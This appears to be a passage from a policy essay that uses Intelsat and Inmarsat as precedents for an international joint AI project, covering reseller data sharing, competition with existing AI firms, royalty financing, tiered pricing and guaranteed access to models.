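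Amazon and Google have some of the same conflicts of interest as Intelsat's Signatories. They invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models, but they also compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies can see its prices and contract terms, and that this might influence how much computing power they give it and how hard they promote its models. But Amazon's preferred shares carry no votes, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by business partners. A national reseller that belonged to a joint project would have inside information and a vote on the wholesale price. Inmarsat's earth station operators were in that position and obtained five years of protection when Inmarsat became a company.

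Resellers also separate a developer from its users. Intelsat did not need to know what callers said to each other, but an AI developer has to know where its models fail, and sales figures are a poor guide to that. A reseller's orders might keep rising while its customers moved their hardest work to a rival model, and the project would learn of the problem only when orders fell.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to get this information through resellers. When it released Fable 5 in June, Anthropic required every platform selling the model to keep customers' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days. On Amazon's service, customers had to agree to share this data with Anthropic. The security firm Securosis complained that Amazon had become a mere "passthrough". For most OpenAI models, Amazon kept only the traffic that its automated checks had flagged, for up to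 30 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

According to the software firm Lushbinary, Anthropic wanted the data to detect attacks and misuse, and promised to use it only for safety, not for training. So Anthropic learned little about how to improve the product, even though sharing was compulsory.

Anthropic also seems to have lost sales because of the rule. Many of the more than 100 business customers it consulted, especially those in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that stored their data, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) lists the issue among several reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Anthropic then began offering to leave the stored data in cloud systems the customer controls.

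A project with a US majority might meet stronger objections from foreign hospitals and ministries. It would be wise to settle the terms in its first reseller contracts, which would need to cover at least:

- how much customers use each model, by country and type of work
- ratings and failed answers that customers agree to share for improving the models
- records for detecting misuse, with limits on where the reseller stores them, who reads them and for how long
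- the project's right to contact customers and run trials with them

ITSO found that a right to information is not enough without a penalty for withholding it. An AI project could charge a higher wholesale price to any reseller that withheld the information.

The project would have a better remedy for problems with resellers if it could also sell access directly. Direct sales would let it control its prices and see failures much sooner, even where privacy rules limited what it could store. It would have to pay for its own sales staff and customer support, and comply with the laws of every country where it sold. Some governments might still insist on a national reseller, at least for public agencies. The best compromise is probably to use several competing resellers and keep the right to sell directly as well.

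### Competing with companies that have a billion users

Intelsat had no commercial satellite rival when it began, and according to Forethought, it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. A joint AI project would start far behind existing AI companies. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users.

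Revenue can also stall quickly. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $50 billion, then stayed there for two months, and its quarterly results were nearly 20 percent below its own projections (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). OpenAI's figure is not strictly comparable with Anthropic's $81 billion, because Anthropic's includes the part of cloud sales that the cloud companies keep.

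AI customers are much freer to leave than Intelsat's were. Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or quit with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, but it had committed to pay cloud companies at least $475 billion. A joint project with commitments on that scale would need its members to cover any shortfall.

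How serious this risk was would depend on the project's relationship with the existing companies.

| | Monopoly by treaty | Open competition | Contract with existing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest satellite precedent | Intelsat in the 1960s | Intelsat in the 1990s | Comsat as Intelsat's manager |
| Source of customers | Few other places to buy the best models | The project must win them | The contractor already has them |
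| User feedback | Plentiful, but less pressure to act on it | Limited at first | Plentiful, if the contractor shares it |
| Main danger | High prices and the cost of compensation | Too few sales to repay the capital | A contractor that favors its own business |

A treaty could give the project a monopoly by banning large training runs elsewhere, as in MacAskill's design. This would be the surest source of revenue, but companies could still sell models trained below the limit, and a country outside the treaty could build its own large models.

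The ban would also take away much of what investors have just bought. Anthropic's shareholders valued it at $1.5 trillion because they expected it to keep building better models. Buying the company at that price would cost more than the training run, which MacAskill estimates at $1 trillion, even without paying the owners of OpenAI or Google. The project could recover part of the cost by taking over Anthropic's computing contracts, since it would need the chips. Washington had no comparable cost when it created Intelsat, because AT&T did not yet have a satellite business to lose.

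A monopoly would also make it hard to judge the project's prices. GAO could not find the cost data it needed to judge Intelsat's prices, and members of an AI project would no longer have other frontier models for comparison.

The project would face open competition, so it would have to offer something better or cheaper than its rivals. OpenAI has already cut the prices of some models to compete. Slow decisions would hurt the project more than they hurt Intelsat, where a satellite took years to build. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes to decide when to release a model, and a rival could release two new models while members were still negotiating.

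Member governments could promise to buy from the project, and they could exempt it from tax, as they did Intelsat. Some customers might also trust it more than a private company. But government orders would have to be very large to support a project on this scale, and private rivals would object to the tax exemption, as Intelsat's did.

Governments could also hire existing AI companies without banning AI training outside the project. This would be the quickest route to revenue because the companies would bring engineers, customers and a way to learn from those customers.

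Under the draft treaty, the project owns the finished model, and members vote on whether to pass the commercial rights to a company. If the contractor sold the model and paid the project a royalty, the project could avoid building a sales organization. But royalties alone would not fund a frontier project at today's prices. A 30 percent royalty on Anthropic's current sales would bring in about $24 billion a year, so a $1 trillion training run would take about 41 years to repay.

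The contractor could also have divided loyalties. Comsat managed Intelsat while answering to its own shareholders, and an AI company might save its best ideas for models it owned outright. It would also have a strong bargaining position. Anthropic, for example, held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, before its share offering. Governments would have to offer such a company something it could not buy, such as a much larger training run or faster permission to build power plants.

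Open competition seems the weakest way to finance a new project, and a contract with a company seems the most practical way to start. But the project would then depend on that company, which would know far more about the business than the project's members.

### One price and guaranteed access

Forethought argues that Intelsat's uniform price helped poorer countries. When competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut its prices, the ban on price discrimination meant it also had to cut them in places where customers would otherwise have paid much more. National telephone monopolies kept most of that saving, but an AI project that sold access directly to users could pass it on to them.

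However, the economics of a uniform price are different for AI. Intelsat's routes with little traffic may have cost more per call than busy ones, whereas a question from Chad costs about as much to answer as one from New York if the same computers handle both. The large cost is training, which the project has to recover from all its users.

Suppose a model costs $700 million to train and $1.50 per customer per month to run, and the project sells access to it for one month. Rich countries have 100 million customers who will each pay up to $10, and poor countries have 100 million who will each pay up to $3.

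| Price | Customers | Left after running costs | Profit or loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 everywhere | 100 million | $850 million | $150 million profit |
| $3 everywhere | 200 million | $300 million | $400 million loss |
| $10 in rich countries, $3 in poor ones | 200 million | $1 billion | $300 million profit |

If the project charges everyone the same price, it must either exclude poor customers or lose money. It can serve everyone by charging two prices, because even the $3 customers pay twice what it costs to serve them. The example exaggerates by giving everyone in a group the same limit, but the running cost is realistic. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue, so it could sell well below its average price and still cover that cost.

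Competition would make the uniform price harder to keep. If a rival offered rich customers the same service for $8, a project that charged everyone $8 would lose $50 million. A project that charged rich customers $8 and poor customers $3 would still make $100 million. So a duty to serve poor countries need not hurt an AI project, but having to charge everyone the same price might.

Charging two prices for model access would create an enforcement problem that Intelsat did not have. Nobody could use a cheap circuit between Paris and Chad to call London from New York, but a customer in a rich country could use a cheap AI account. The project would have to check who its customers were and limit how much each could buy.

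Guaranteed access would be harder to promise than a low price. In June 2026, Anthropic cited a US export control order when it asked Amazon to withdraw Fable 5 from all customers, three days after they had gained access, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic later made the model available again. Half of a joint project's computers would be in the United States, so a treaty guarantee would mean little unless the US government also agreed not to use export controls against the project's customers. ITSO's promise to its members similarly depended on American regulators.

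The project would also need enough computing power to keep its promise during a shortage, when rivals could drop their least profitable customers. This might cost less than Intelsat's spare capacity did, because AI chips held in reserve could do research until customers needed them, whereas an idle satellite circuit earns nothing. Anthropic spends about four times as much on computing for research as on serving customers. A project with a similar balance could meet a large surge in demand by delaying its research.

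Finally, a duty to serve everyone could conflict with safety. A private company can refuse a suspicious customer or withdraw a dangerous model, and a joint project would need the same freedom. Its treaty could guarantee access to an older model that had passed its safety tests, so that the project could withdraw a newer model without cutting off a country's hospitals. Inmarsat's duty to carry distress calls lasted partly because it was narrow enough for IMSO to test. Inspectors could also test the guarantee of access to the older model, by measuring whether it was available and how quickly it responded.
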